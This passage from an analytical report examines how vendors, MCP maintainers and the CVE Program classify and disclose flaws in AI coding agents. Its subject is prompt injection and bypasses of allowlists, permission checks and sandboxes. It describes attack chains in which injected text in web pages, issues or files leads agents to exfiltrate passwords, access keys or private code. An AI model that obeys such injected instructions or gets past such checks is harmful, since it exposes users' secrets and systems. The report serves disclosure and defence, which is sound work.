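- FastMCP's maintainers said that the MCP specification requires STDIO to start a program.

Microsoft's position is less certain. The newsletter Ninzaverse paraphrases it as "works as designed, trust your workspace", which is consistent with the researchers' list of rejected reports, since the list includes GitHub Copilot.

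flyingpenguin, whose author also promotes a security gateway for agents, takes the similar answers as a sign of shallow thinking across the industry. They could equally mean that the vendors are right. But the agreement is weak evidence either way, since all of these companies build on the same specification and all of them would have more work to do if they gave a different answer.

### The case for holding applications responsible

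A host that starts local programs has to run commands. Most programming languages have a standard function for this, and if a web application passes untrusted text to that function, the flaw is in the application. By this argument, the flaw is also in the application if it passes untrusted text to the MCP SDK.

The SDK also lacks the information needed to refuse a dangerous command. A request to run a certain Python script looks the same whether it came from the developer's own settings or from a stranger's web form. Only the application can check who sent it and what that person is allowed to do. The missing role check in LiteLLM is therefore a more useful diagnosis than an unsafe SDK, because developers can fix it without stopping administrators from adding servers.

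Letta and DocsGPT are even clearer cases. Their developers had chosen not to offer STDIO to users, but left it working behind the interface.

The four tests for a wrong tool call give the same result here. A developer who edits their own configuration file crosses no trust boundary and gains nothing, because they can already run any command. A stranger who edits a configuration through LangFlow gains control of someone else's server, even though the SDK does the same thing in both cases.

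Smimite writes in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that he found the research worth reading and audited an MCP server at his company in response. But he thought the research's headline framed "a narrower technical finding than a casual reader might assume".

### The case for changing the SDKs

OX Security's main argument is that a few groups maintain the SDKs, while tens of thousands of developers, many with no security training, build on them. "Developers are not security engineers", the researchers said in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. The SDK's interface did not warn developers that passing user input to it would let users run any command.

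Besides its own findings, OX Security lists five CVEs that other researchers had obtained for similar flaws, including ones in Cursor, WeKnora and MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own testing tool. When so many teams misuse an interface in the same way, its design is probably part of the cause, even if each team also made an error.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) similarly advises against treating MCP's risks as separate problems to patch in individual endpoints, and calls for changes starting with the protocol's design. The passage concerns agents that call new tools on their own, trust one another's output or share too much context, so it supports this general approach but not any particular change to STDIO.

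OX Security overstates how quickly an SDK change would work when it writes that the change would have "instantly protected" millions of users. Developers would have to adopt the new SDK in each product, and users would then have to update. Hosts that start servers with their own code would not benefit. Still, updating a dependency is easier than designing a defence, and new products would be safer from the start.

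Both arguments can be right. Anthropic could have denied that the SDK had a vulnerability and still made it harder to misuse. According to flyingpenguin, the company instead updated its security documentation to advise developers to use STDIO adapters with caution.

### Would the proposed changes work?

OX Security proposed several changes, from a list of permitted commands to security checks in registries. Each would help against some of the attacks.

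With an allowlist of commands, the SDK would start only approved programs. LiteLLM adopted this approach and now permits seven launchers, including npx, Python and Docker. The drawback is that a server that starts with any other program, such as a company's own compiled tool, no longer runs unless an administrator adds that program to the list.

Allowlists protect less than they seem to, because the launchers they permit are designed to run other code. The researchers bypassed the allowlists in Flowise and Upsonic through the launchers' arguments. WeKnora permitted only two launchers and blocked some dangerous arguments, yet GitLab's *CVE-2026-30861* (2026) describes a bypass available to anyone who registered an account. LiteLLM's more important change was probably to restrict its two test functions to administrators.

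flyingpenguin argues that Flowise did what Anthropic expects of developers and failed anyway, so Anthropic cannot leave the job to them. But the same trick would defeat a similar allowlist inside the SDK. Flowise is better evidence that filtering commands is difficult than that Anthropic should be the one to do it.

An application can avoid this weakness by fixing the arguments too. OX Security suggested that developers prepare a set of complete commands and let users choose among them. This would work well for a public website, but in a coding agent it would remove a main attraction of MCP, the freedom to connect any server, including one the developer has just written.

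The host could launch servers only from manifests, which are files that describe a server and how to start it. It would refuse any command that did not come from a manifest. Existing configuration files that contain a command directly would stop working until someone wrote a manifest for each server, which would be a burden for people who use private scripts or servers still in development.

The protection would depend on who can write manifests. A website could offer only manifests its operator had approved, so strangers could no longer supply a command. In a coding agent, an injected instruction that can change the MCP configuration might also be able to add a manifest, unless the host protected the manifest files or accepted only signed ones.

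A reader who develops agent software, commenting on the Tom's Hardware article, raised the broader objection that an attacker who controls both the launch command and the server can use a harmless command and put the malicious code in the server. This objection is strong where users install servers from a registry, but weaker for a web form, where a strict manifest rule would stop the attacker from choosing the server.

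OX Security also wanted server registries to require security manifests signed by developers with verified identities. This requirement would make malicious servers harder to publish anonymously and easier to trace. A signed manifest would not show that a server is safe, since a verified developer can publish malicious code or lose control of an account.

A "dangerous mode" setting would require developers to state in the code that their application may run arbitrary commands. This option would disrupt existing applications the least, because each would need only a small edit, and reviewers could search for the setting. But it would not stop any attack by itself. Every coding agent that reads launch commands from a configuration file would have to turn it on, so developers of these agents would soon see it as routine. It would be most useful in web applications, where a developer might not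 have realised that a form could run programs.

None of these changes replaces a check on who may set the command. The best case is for adding the dangerous mode setting to the SDKs, because it gives developers the missing warning with few drawbacks.

### What the MCP project counts as a vulnerability

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* covers flaws in the specification and the official SDKs. It lists problems with the protocol itself, bypasses of authentication or authorisation, injection and memory errors, sandbox escapes, session hijacking, leaked tokens and access to another customer's data.

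Maintainers had handled Yang and colleagues' report about access tokens as compliance work. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes accepting tokens meant for other services as breaking "a fundamental OAuth security boundary" (OAuth is a standard for granting access), so there is now a good case for treating a similar report as a security matter.

The full policy, in SECURITY.md, describes the project's trust model and lists intentional behaviours that do not count as vulnerabilities. One of the most common is an attack between the two sides of a STDIO connection. The project reasons that a malicious server can already run any code once the host has started it, and a malicious client already controls the server it started. The SDK therefore does not protect either side from the other.

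The project asks people to report a flaw as an ordinary bug if it only lets one side crash, hang or overload the other. The flaw remains in scope if an attacker can also reach the same code over a network, or if it lets an attacker escape a sandbox. An organisation that runs STDIO servers with reduced permissions must enforce the privilege separation itself, because "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox".

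This boundary addresses only part of OX Security's complaint. It applies to the malicious servers in registries, which can do harm as soon as they start. But a stranger who types a command into LangFlow is on neither side of a STDIO connection, because the server does not exist yet. The policy does cover injection caused by a flaw in an SDK, so the dispute is still over whether an SDK is flawed if it runs whatever command an application gives it. Anthropic said it is not, and the trust model fits Anthropic's position better than the researchers'.

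The project takes reports privately through GitHub, though it used HackerOne when Yang and colleagues sent theirs. The maintainers of the SDK named in a report check whether other SDKs have the same flaw, because many share patterns. They then try to release fixes and advisories together, so that one SDK's announcement does not expose the rest. If the cause lies in the specification, they take it to the specification's maintainers. GitHub assigns any CVE.

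This means the project already has a procedure for the kind of change OX Security wanted across every language, but the procedure begins only if maintainers accept that there is a flaw to fix.

### Who decides now that Anthropic has given MCP away

Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. OX Security first contacted Anthropic about a month later and still described MCP as "created and maintained by Anthropic" in its announcement. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic remained responsible for the reference SDKs after the transfer.

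Whether Anthropic can decide on a fix alone therefore depends on what the fix would change. It controls how Claude Code starts servers, just as Google controls how Gemini CLI does. If Anthropic maintains an SDK, it can add a warning or a dangerous mode setting there. A requirement that every host launch servers from manifests would belong in the specification and would also affect competitors' products, so Anthropic's rejection of a private report should not settle the matter.

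Outsiders can raise such proposals in the MCP project's Security Interest Group. The group's listed subjects include the isolation of STDIO servers and how clients can verify the programs they start. Anyone can join and add a topic to its monthly call. The group can assess a proposal and pass it on, but the working group or maintainers responsible for that part of MCP make the decision.

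## Is a successful prompt injection a vulnerability in itself?

OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about which company should fix a risky design. Vendors and researchers also disagree about whether a successful prompt injection, in which the model follows an attacker's text, is a flaw in the product at all.

### Three positions on prompt injection

- **The model-limit position:** Language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data and nobody can patch that, so a successful injection is not a flaw in the product.
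- **The outcome position:** Any route that lets an outsider steal data or run code is a vulnerability, whatever the cause.
- **The missing-check position:** The flaw is in the ordinary software around the model, which should have stopped a misled model from doing harm.

OpenAI took the model-limit position when it argued that model security issues do not suit bounty programmes, though it now pays bounties for some prompt injections. Google's list of known issues for Antigravity comes close to the same position. Microsoft's severity scale fits the outcome position, as do the reports of many security companies, which have a commercial interest in a broad definition of a vulnerability. Ari Marzouk, a security researcher who found dozens of flaws in AI code editors, is the clearest advocate of the missing-check position.

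Vendors often combine positions on this question. GitHub regards all issue text as untrusted input, so it rejects reports that such text influenced what its coding agent did inside the assigned repository. But it accepts a report if the agent reaches a secret or network resource outside that repository. GitHub therefore expects attackers to mislead the model sometimes, and judges the product by whether it limits the damage.

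The model-limit and missing-check positions are compatible in this way. The outcome position conflicts with both when an injection causes real harm but no check has failed.

### IDEsaster: attacks through ordinary editor features

In December 2025, Marzouk disclosed more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and in extensions that add agents to editors. He called them IDEsaster, after IDE (integrated development environment). The Hacker News (2025) listed Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline among the affected products, and reported that 24 of the flaws had CVEs.

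The attacks share a chain of three steps:

1. The agent reads text from a file, web page or MCP server, and the model treats part of it as an instruction.
2. The model calls a tool that the host runs without asking the user, such as one that edits files in the project.
3. The edited file triggers a legitimate feature of the editor, which sends data out or starts a program.

Many editors check a data file against a schema, which describes what the file should contain. If the file gives a web address for the schema, the editor downloads the schema from there. A misled agent can change that address to one that points to the attacker's site and contains stolen data, so the editor's request delivers the data to the attacker. The agent can also change a project setting that determines which program the editor uses for a routine job, so that the editor starts the attacker's program.

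Editors had these features long before they had agents. Marzouk argued that vendors had left the underlying editor out of their threat models because its features had seemed safe for years. He told The Hacker News he was most surprised that several of the chains affected every AI editor he tested. This is partly because many of these products build on VS Code and inherit its features, though Zed and Junie do not.

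IDEsaster supports the missing-check position because a vendor can break the attack chain without making the model immune to injection. The host can require the user's approval before it writes a settings file, or the editor can stop downloading schemas from unknown sites. Either change works no matter how the attacker words the instruction.

### Which step the CVE records describe

The table shows how five of the IDEsaster records describe the weakness.

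| CVE | Product | Weakness in the record | Step in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-49150 | Cursor | The editor downloaded schemas by default without confirmation | Editor feature |
| CVE-2025-54130 | Cursor | Changing an existing settings file needed approval, but creating one did not | Tool call |
| CVE-2025-53097 | Roo Code | A search tool ignored the setting that limits reading to the project | Tool call |
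| CVE-2025-55012 | Zed | The agent could bypass permission checks and change a project's configuration | Tool call |
| CVE-2025-53773 | GitHub Copilot | Command injection, with no further detail | Unclear |

Four of the five records describe a faulty permission check or an unsafe default. When the Cursor and Roo Code records mention prompt injection, they describe it as a step the attacker has already completed.

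This pattern is weaker evidence for the missing-check position than it looks. It rests on only five of the 24 records. CVE writers also have to state which versions a flaw affects, which encourages them to describe the part the vendor could change, even if they believe the model was also at fault.

Later records for GitHub Copilot CLI, the version of Copilot that runs in a terminal, are similar. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29783* (2026) describes an error in the check that decides whether a shell command only reads data, which let certain commands pass as "read-only" while hiding others inside them. The record mentions prompt injection as one way to influence the agent's commands, alongside the user's own instructions. In CVE-2026-45033, described by Rapid7, a malicious repository nested inside a project could run code without any injected instructions when the agent performed ordinary operations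 with the version control program git.

*Copilot or Coconspirator* goes further and labels each part of an attack separately. It describes how a researcher tricked GitHub's coding agent into adding a weakness to a project's build process. The attacker submitted a feature request and waited for a maintainer to assign it to Copilot. When assigning it, the maintainer could not see the malicious text, even by retrieving the raw request. The researcher listed prompt injection as one of three issues in the chain. Another was CWE-367, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. GitHub could fix that timing error without settling whether the injection was a vulnerability.

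Claude Code is the difficult IDEsaster case to classify. Anthropic responded with a security warning in its documentation rather than a CVE. When a developer runs Claude Code in an editor's terminal and lets it edit files automatically, it can change a file that the editor then acts on. Claude Code has permission to write the file and the editor is designed to read it, so each company can say its own software worked correctly.

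The missing-check position does not settle this case, because it is unclear which company should have provided the check. The agent's maker could require approval before any change to an editor's settings, even in automatic mode. The editor's maker could stop trusting settings that an agent may have written. Anthropic's warning leaves the choice to users, which is consistent with the company's rule that the consequences of automatic edits are not vulnerabilities.

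### What the CWE catalogue contains

MITRE's CWE catalogue has had an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, since November 2024. The entry covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model can't distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. It is a subtype of CWE-77, command injection, and CVE records may cite it as a root cause.

Unlike the model-limit position, this definition treats prompt injection as a software weakness, but it places the weakness in how the product constructs the prompt. According to the same entry, the model often has no way to tell which text is malicious. If so, a developer can make injection harder by constructing prompts carefully but may not be able to prevent it.

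The entry is also a poor fit for coding agents. MITRE advises that a different CWE may be needed when the prompt includes third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". In indirect injection, the instructions arrive through a file or web page, as they do in most attacks on coding agents. Another entry, CWE-1426, covers products that fail to validate a generative model's output, which is closer to the view that the vulnerability is a missing check.

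Few records cite CWE-1427. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19. Even if all 19 came from IDEsaster, at least five of its 24 CVEs would have to be filed elsewhere, and at least three of the 19 clearly did not:

- CVE-2024-3303 let an attacker use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue in GitLab.
- CVE-2026-46580 concerns Eclipse Theia, a framework for building code editors. It automatically loaded prompt files from a project, so a malicious repository could change the agent's system prompt.
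- CVE-2026-18733 let an injection get past the consent step for a shell tool in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools.

The GitLab record describes the injection and what the attacker gained. The other two also identify a specific fault in the software, so a record that cites CWE-1427 can still be about a missing check.

Counts of prompt injection vulnerabilities may include unrelated flaws. vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 17 records, including one for a building-controls installer that loads an attacker's file in place of the legitimate one. That flaw has no apparent connection to language models and is probably misfiled.

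### The Copilot CLI attack that GitHub rejected

An attack that Adversa AI published in October 2026 is harder to classify than IDEsaster because the user had turned off the obvious check. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes the test. A user asked GitHub Copilot CLI to read a web page while the agent was in autopilot mode, which carries out steps without asking first. The page contained scrambled instructions and the means to unscramble them. The agent decoded the instructions and adopted them as its own plan. The contents of a production password file reached the attacker's server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed the transfer.

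Whether the attack succeeded depended on the model. One model carried it out in half of the attempts, and two others refused. Copilot CLI can choose the model automatically, and Adversa AI says the user then doesn't see which one is running.

GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability, as *GitHub Copilot CLI、暗号化プロンプトで開発者の秘密情報を外部送信するサイバー攻撃を研究者が実証* (三村, 2026) also reported. According to Heaton, GitHub declined because the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

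GitHub can make a reasonable case from its own rules. Its documentation describes permission prompts as "a key safety mechanism" in Copilot CLI, and the developer had chosen autopilot, a mode that doesn't require them. GitHub's rule on missing confirmations therefore did not apply. The agent also ran on the developer's machine with the developer's access, so it did not reach anything the developer could not.

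GitHub's stated reason is weaker than this argument. The user asked the agent to read a page, not to obey it. Developers often need an agent to read documentation they have not seen, and checking the page first would not have helped much because the instructions were scrambled. Users who let Copilot choose the model also could not avoid the one that followed those instructions.

The two refusals also count against a simple version of the model-limit position. If every model were equally vulnerable, GitHub could do little about the attack. But GitHub decides which models the automatic setting can choose, so it could reduce the risk by excluding the one that complied. This would not solve the general problem, because a model that refused the instructions on this page might follow those on another.

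Under the outcome position, the attack is plainly a vulnerability because an outsider obtained production passwords. Under the missing-check position, the classification depends on what an autonomous mode should do once it no longer asks for the user's approval. One view is that the user accepted the loss of protection. Another is that the vendor should replace the user's judgement with another control, such as the second model in Claude Code's auto mode. That model can also make mistakes, but its use shows that a vendor can offer autonomy without removing every check.

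Comparing this decision with three others on Copilot CLI shows that GitHub mostly follows the missing-check position, with one apparent exception.

| Report | What failed | GitHub's decision |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-29783 | The check for read-only commands | Vulnerability |
| CVE-2026-45033 | The handling of nested git repositories | Vulnerability, fixed in version 1.0.43 |
| PromptArmor | Commands ran without the user's approval | Known issue without significant risk |
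| Adversa AI | No required confirmation, because autopilot was on | Not a vulnerability |

The exception is *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware*, a report by the security company PromptArmor. It describes an indirect injection that led the agent to download and run a program with no user action after the first request. GitHub validated the finding in February 2026 but refused a bounty, and said only that it might make the feature stricter. GitHub's rule on missing confirmations seems to cover commands that run without approval. GitHub may have decided that this command never required approval, but it did not explain that in its short reply.

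### How to reproduce a flaw that appears half the time

Prompt injections do not work every time, so a list of steps to reproduce one may not convince a vendor. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an attack in which Copilot Chat sometimes followed instructions hidden in a filename. Microsoft asked Tenable for screenshots or a video, which can show that an attack worked once but not how often it works.

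A success rate is more useful. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives this chance for three success rates.

| True success rate | Chance of seeing it in one attempt | Chance of seeing it in five attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 5 |
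| 10% | 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 299 |

A single failed attempt to reproduce an attack is a poor reason to close a report. Even if an attack works half the time, staff who try it once have a 50% chance of missing it.

The finder also needs to report the number of attempts along with the success rate. Five successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 24% to 76%. Fifty successes in 100 attempts narrow that range to about 40% to 60%. The sample size matters when a policy sets a threshold, as OpenAI's does at 50%.

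The choice of model can make even a careful test misleading. Adversa AI's attack would just meet a 50% threshold on the model that complied and fall below it on the two that refused. If Copilot chose among the three equally often, the overall success rate would be about 17%. If a vendor tested only one of the models that refused, it might conclude that the attack did not work. MITRE advises developers to run each test several times and to test again whenever they adopt or update a model.

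Exploiting a race condition such as CWE-367 depends on timing and may take many attempts. Security teams still treat these flaws as vulnerabilities because an attacker can keep trying. A vendor that dismissed a prompt injection only because it worked intermittently would be setting a higher bar for vulnerabilities in language models than in other software.

Treating the missing or faulty check as the vulnerability, rather than the injection, makes reports easier to verify. For example, an engineer can test the read-only check in Copilot CLI by giving it a suspicious command directly and seeing how it classifies the command. No model is involved, so the result should be the same every time. A finder who can isolate the faulty check this way has a much better chance of persuading a vendor than one who can show only that the whole attack sometimes works.

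### What counts as a fix?

Blocking the text of a reported attack is the quickest fix but the least reliable. *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) describes GitLost, an attack that the security company Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. Anyone could get an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows to reveal code from an organisation's private repositories by submitting text to one of its public repositories. The agent refused the instruction at first but complied after the attacker added a single word. Adversa AI's attack used scrambled text to get past filters for suspicious wording.

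Filters work best when the input has a fixed format. In one of MITRE's examples, a program expects the number of a CWE entry, so its developer can reject anything else. A coding agent has to read comments, web pages and error messages, which can contain almost any text. MITRE nevertheless rates cleaning user-controlled input as highly effective, which seems too optimistic for coding agents.

A vendor can also train the model to resist injections or add a warning to its system prompt. These changes may lower the success rate, but their effect is hard to verify. An attack that fails 30 times in a row after a change could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures, and the test covers only the wordings that staff tried. MITRE warns that developers cannot confirm they have eliminated dangerous behaviour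 without thorough testing and continuous monitoring.

Closing the route that an attack uses to do harm gives a clearer result. OODA Loop's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes a 2025 attack that sent stolen data out through Camo, a GitHub service that normally protects users when pages load outside images. GitHub blocked this use of Camo, which closed the route however the attacker worded the prompt. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes another case, in which the software incorrectly checked whether a website was on the user's trusted list. Correcting the check fixed the flaw, even though the model could still follow malicious text.

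Each such fix covers only one route. An editor has many features that send requests or start programs, and an attacker can look for another route among them. IDEsaster produced more than 30 reports partly for this reason.

Limiting the agent's access protects against more attacks at once. The workflow in GitLost had standing read access to all of the organisation's repositories, public and private. If it could have read only the public one, no wording would have made it reveal private code. Heaton similarly recommends keeping production passwords off developers' machines, which would have greatly reduced what Adversa AI's attack could steal. But an agent with less access can also do less work, and a developer who wants it to compare code across several private repositories will have to restore some of that access.

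## When does a flaw get a CVE and a public advisory?

A vendor that fixes a flaw must also decide whether to tell users that older versions are unsafe. The CVE Program's rules cover part of this decision, but they rely heavily on the judgement of the CNA, which is often the vendor.

### Who decides whether to assign a CVE

Under the CVE Program's current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, a CNA should assign a CVE if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is public or likely to become public, and the product is within the CNA's scope. The flaw does not need to reach a minimum severity or have a fix. A CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, and the rules name artificial intelligence as an example. If the CNA cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign the CVE.

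The CNA with the most suitable scope gets the first opportunity to assign. This is usually the vendor, if the vendor is a CNA. The next step depends on the vendor's answer and on whether the flaw is public:

- **Public flaw, and the vendor refuses or does not answer within 72 hours.** A Root, which is an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, must decide whether there is a vulnerability. If there is, it must direct another CNA to assign the CVE within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.
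- **Private flaw that the vendor does not consider a vulnerability.** The finder has to go through the dispute procedure.
- **Private flaw that the vendor accepts but will not number.** A finder that is itself a CNA with suitable scope may assign the CVE. Other finders may ask a CNA of last resort.
- **Vendor that is not a CNA.** Another CNA may assign if its scope covers the flaw. MITRE usually handles cases in which the vendor has no CNA of its own.

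Security companies can also be CNAs for flaws they find or coordinate, and one of them, VulnCheck, assigned a CVE for Cursor.

Another rule is relevant to the dispute between OX Security and Anthropic. When a product is vulnerable because of another product's functionality or specification, the CNA must assign a separate CVE to each vulnerable product if that functionality can be used safely, and a single CVE to the shared design if it can't. Applications can use the MCP SDKs safely by fixing the launch command in their own code, so this rule supports the separate CVEs for LiteLLM, DocsGPT and the others.

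### Appeals and the "disputed" tag

A finder who disagrees with a refusal should first try to settle the dispute with the CNA. Under an earlier version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, an unresolved dispute then moved up through the Roots to a council of Roots. The CVE Program (2025) announced an updated policy, which its board approved on 2 July 2025.

These appeals also occur outside AI. bagder, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, posted a MITRE notice that a reporter had appealed curl's refusal to assign a CVE. The maintainers thought the circumstances made the flaw unsuitable for one. CVE Board minutes describe another case in which a vendor's CNA disagreed with a second CNA acting for a researcher. The second CNA published the record.

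Someone can also dispute a CVE after publication. The "disputed" tag shows that the parties disagree about a record, and the CNA must add an explanation. The record stays public, unlike a rejected one, which the CNA has withdrawn. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects*, an analysis of 2025 records, found that about 85% of the published CVEs that had received the tag still carried it, and that CNAs had rejected only 18.

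At an October meeting of the CVE Board (2025), one suggestion was to have a group with several perspectives make final decisions on disputes. Other participants preferred to show both positions and let users judge. For a company that runs coding agents, a disputed record is much more useful than no record, because scanners can still match it to an installed version.

### How a vendor's threat model affects the answer

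The definition of a vulnerability includes conditions that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". The vendor writes the explicit policy, usually in its documentation, and the CNA has to judge what the implicit policy is. If the vendor is also the CNA, the same company states what the product protects against and decides whether an attack violated that policy.

Some CNAs say openly that a product's documented boundary affects whether they assign a CVE. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE Criteria* covers the programming language Gleam, in which developers can mark code as internal. Calling that code directly is outside the "supported security boundary", so an attack that depends on it is unlikely to qualify for a CVE. Anthropic made a similar argument when it told Wiz that the GhostApproval attack was outside its threat model.

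The rules limit this influence. If a vendor finds that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but there is no matching rule for accepting a vendor's denial. CNAs should also treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially if the resulting behaviour is surprising or poorly documented, but not well-documented changes that an authorised user made.

The rule on settings helps GitHub's case for rejecting Adversa AI's attack on Copilot CLI, because the user had turned on autopilot. Anthropic would find it harder to make that argument about Claude Code's auto mode, because auto mode is now the default in interactive sessions. But Anthropic could cite another rule, which says that the ability to get past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. A single mistake by the model that reviews actions in auto mode would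 probably not qualify for a CVE, but a coding error that let commands skip the review probably would.

### Guidance on AI systems

The CVE Program has had a working group on AI since August 2024, according to *No CVE No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran. By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products. The CVE Board's minutes say the draft was meant to clarify when flaws such as prompt injection should receive CVEs. The group said most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models.

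NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the same position. This view is consistent with the missing-check position on prompt injection, because a coding agent's host is an application.

The board discussed publishing the playbook as a white paper or blog post, which would advise CNAs without changing the rules. In July 2026, the CVE Program held a forum on a different problem, the growing number of flaws that people find with AI. The forum's notes (CVE Program, 2026) describe heavier workloads at every stage from triage to CVE assignment.

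### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, an attack he had studied with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. It affected agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three companies paid bounties, but none assigned a CVE or published an advisory.

The agents worked with GitHub Actions, a service that can run automated jobs when someone proposes a code change (a pull request) or files an issue, such as a bug report. On a public repository, a stranger can do either. Guan put instructions in the text of pull requests and issues, and the agents followed them and revealed access keys on GitHub, where he could read them. For Copilot, the instructions were invisible on the normal page, and a maintainer first had to assign the issue to the agent.

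The table draws on Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026) and two news accounts, Lyons's *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (2026) and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| Vendor and agent | Bounty | Vendor's explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code Security Review | $100 in November 2025, after a report in October | The tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked one command and updated the documentation |
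| Google, Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | None made public | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub, Copilot Agent | $500 in March 2026 | A known "architectural limitation" | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

These explanations concern the flaws, but none of the companies publicly explained why it had not assigned a CVE. None answered Lyons's questions before her article appeared.

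Anthropic's decision is the hardest to reconcile with its own rating of the flaw, a CVSS score of 9.4, which is in the Critical range. Anthropic was not yet a CNA, but that need not have prevented a CVE, because GitHub has assigned CVEs for other Claude Code flaws, including the one described in OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026).

Anthropic's best defence is its documentation, which tells users to run the tool only on trusted pull requests. It also recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer's approval before outside contributors can start a workflow. But Anthropic updated this part of the documentation after Guan's report, so earlier users may not have seen the warning. Promoting a tool for its ability to find security problems in pull requests also implies that it can safely read a malicious one, and the CVE Program lets CNAs consider such implicit claims as well as written policy.

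GitHub first closed the report as Informative, calling it a known issue that its staff could not reproduce. Guan then used the product's code to show that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of theft, and GitHub reopened the report. Under the CVE rules, a vendor's earlier knowledge of a flaw is not a reason to withhold a CVE.

The case for a CVE differs among Copilot's three protections. The first was a scanner that looked for text resembling an access key, an inherently imperfect technique that an attacker could get past by disguising the key. The second removed secrets from the process that ran the agent's commands but left them readable in related processes. This looks more like a specific error in the software, which the rules can treat as a vulnerability. The third was a firewall, which allowed the agent to send data to GitHub because the agent's normal work required it.

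The number of exposed repositories is unknown. By default, GitHub does not give secrets to jobs started by pull requests from forks, so many projects that used these tools would have been safe from attacks through pull requests. Guan said that some repositories use riskier settings. His post describes demonstrations, not thefts from real users.

Existing rules forbid CNAs from rejecting a flaw merely because it involves AI. GitLab's prompt injection flaw received a CVE with a 2024 number, and CIRCL's copy of that record lists the affected GitLab versions, as a record for an ordinary flaw would. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* therefore goes too far when it attributes the companies' silence to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents.

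Anthropic has since changed its approach to at least some similar attacks. Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* reports that the company became a CNA on 28 July 2026, with authority to assign CVEs for software it develops, maintains or distributes. In August, researchers presented further attacks that began with a malicious GitHub issue and affected agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, Anthropic released several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316. The later flaws may have involved clearer coding errors, but the CVE shows that Anthropic does not rule out a CVE merely because an attack begins with prompt injection.

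### Who learns about a flaw without a CVE

A vendor that does not assign a CVE may still tell some users about the flaw. The table compares the usual responses.

| Response | Example | Who is likely to learn of the flaw | Who is likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE and advisory | CVE-2026-24053 in Claude Code | Security teams, scanner users and readers of the advisory | People who follow neither |
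| Vendor bulletin without a CVE | LiteLLM's notice, while its CVE record was not yet public | Customers who follow the vendor's news | Organisations that rely on scanners |
| Documentation change | Anthropic's warning about untrusted pull requests | People setting up the tool | Existing users, who have little reason to reread the instructions |
| Silent fix | Claude Code's network sandbox, version 2.1.88 | People who study code changes, including attackers | Most users |
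| Server-side change | GitHub's block on the image service used to steal data from Copilot Chat | The vendor and the finder, unless one of them publishes | Users whose data leaked before the change |

Claude Code's network sandbox is meant to block connections to any server the user has not approved. Guan found that a malformed server name could get past this check. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape* dates the flaw from 20 October 2025 to 31 March 2026, when Anthropic released version 2.1.88.

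Anthropic said it had found and fixed the problem before Guan reported it, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*. The dates support this, since Anthropic made the code change public on 27 March and Guan sent his report on 3 April. But who found the flaw first makes no difference to users who had relied on the sandbox for five months. Anthropic assigned no CVE and left the fix out of the release notes, as it apparently did with Claude Code's symlink warning. Most users therefore had no reason to look for the public code change, which attackers could study.

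Lyons (2026) reports in *Even Claude agrees* that this was the second such fix in five months. In the earlier case, a setting that should have blocked all network access allowed all of it. The release notes described the repair only as a fix to "proxy DNS resolution". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* lists the flaw as CVE-2025-66479, an identifier Anthropic obtained for the sandbox library but not for Claude Code itself.

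Guan objected to the lack of a CVE for Claude Code, but the rules support Anthropic here because products that share the same vulnerable code must share one CVE. His complaint about the missing advisory is stronger. Claude Code users needed to know that the library's flaw affected them, and a scanner that checked only their Claude Code version would probably not have flagged it.

### Do automatic updates and hosted services make a CVE unnecessary?

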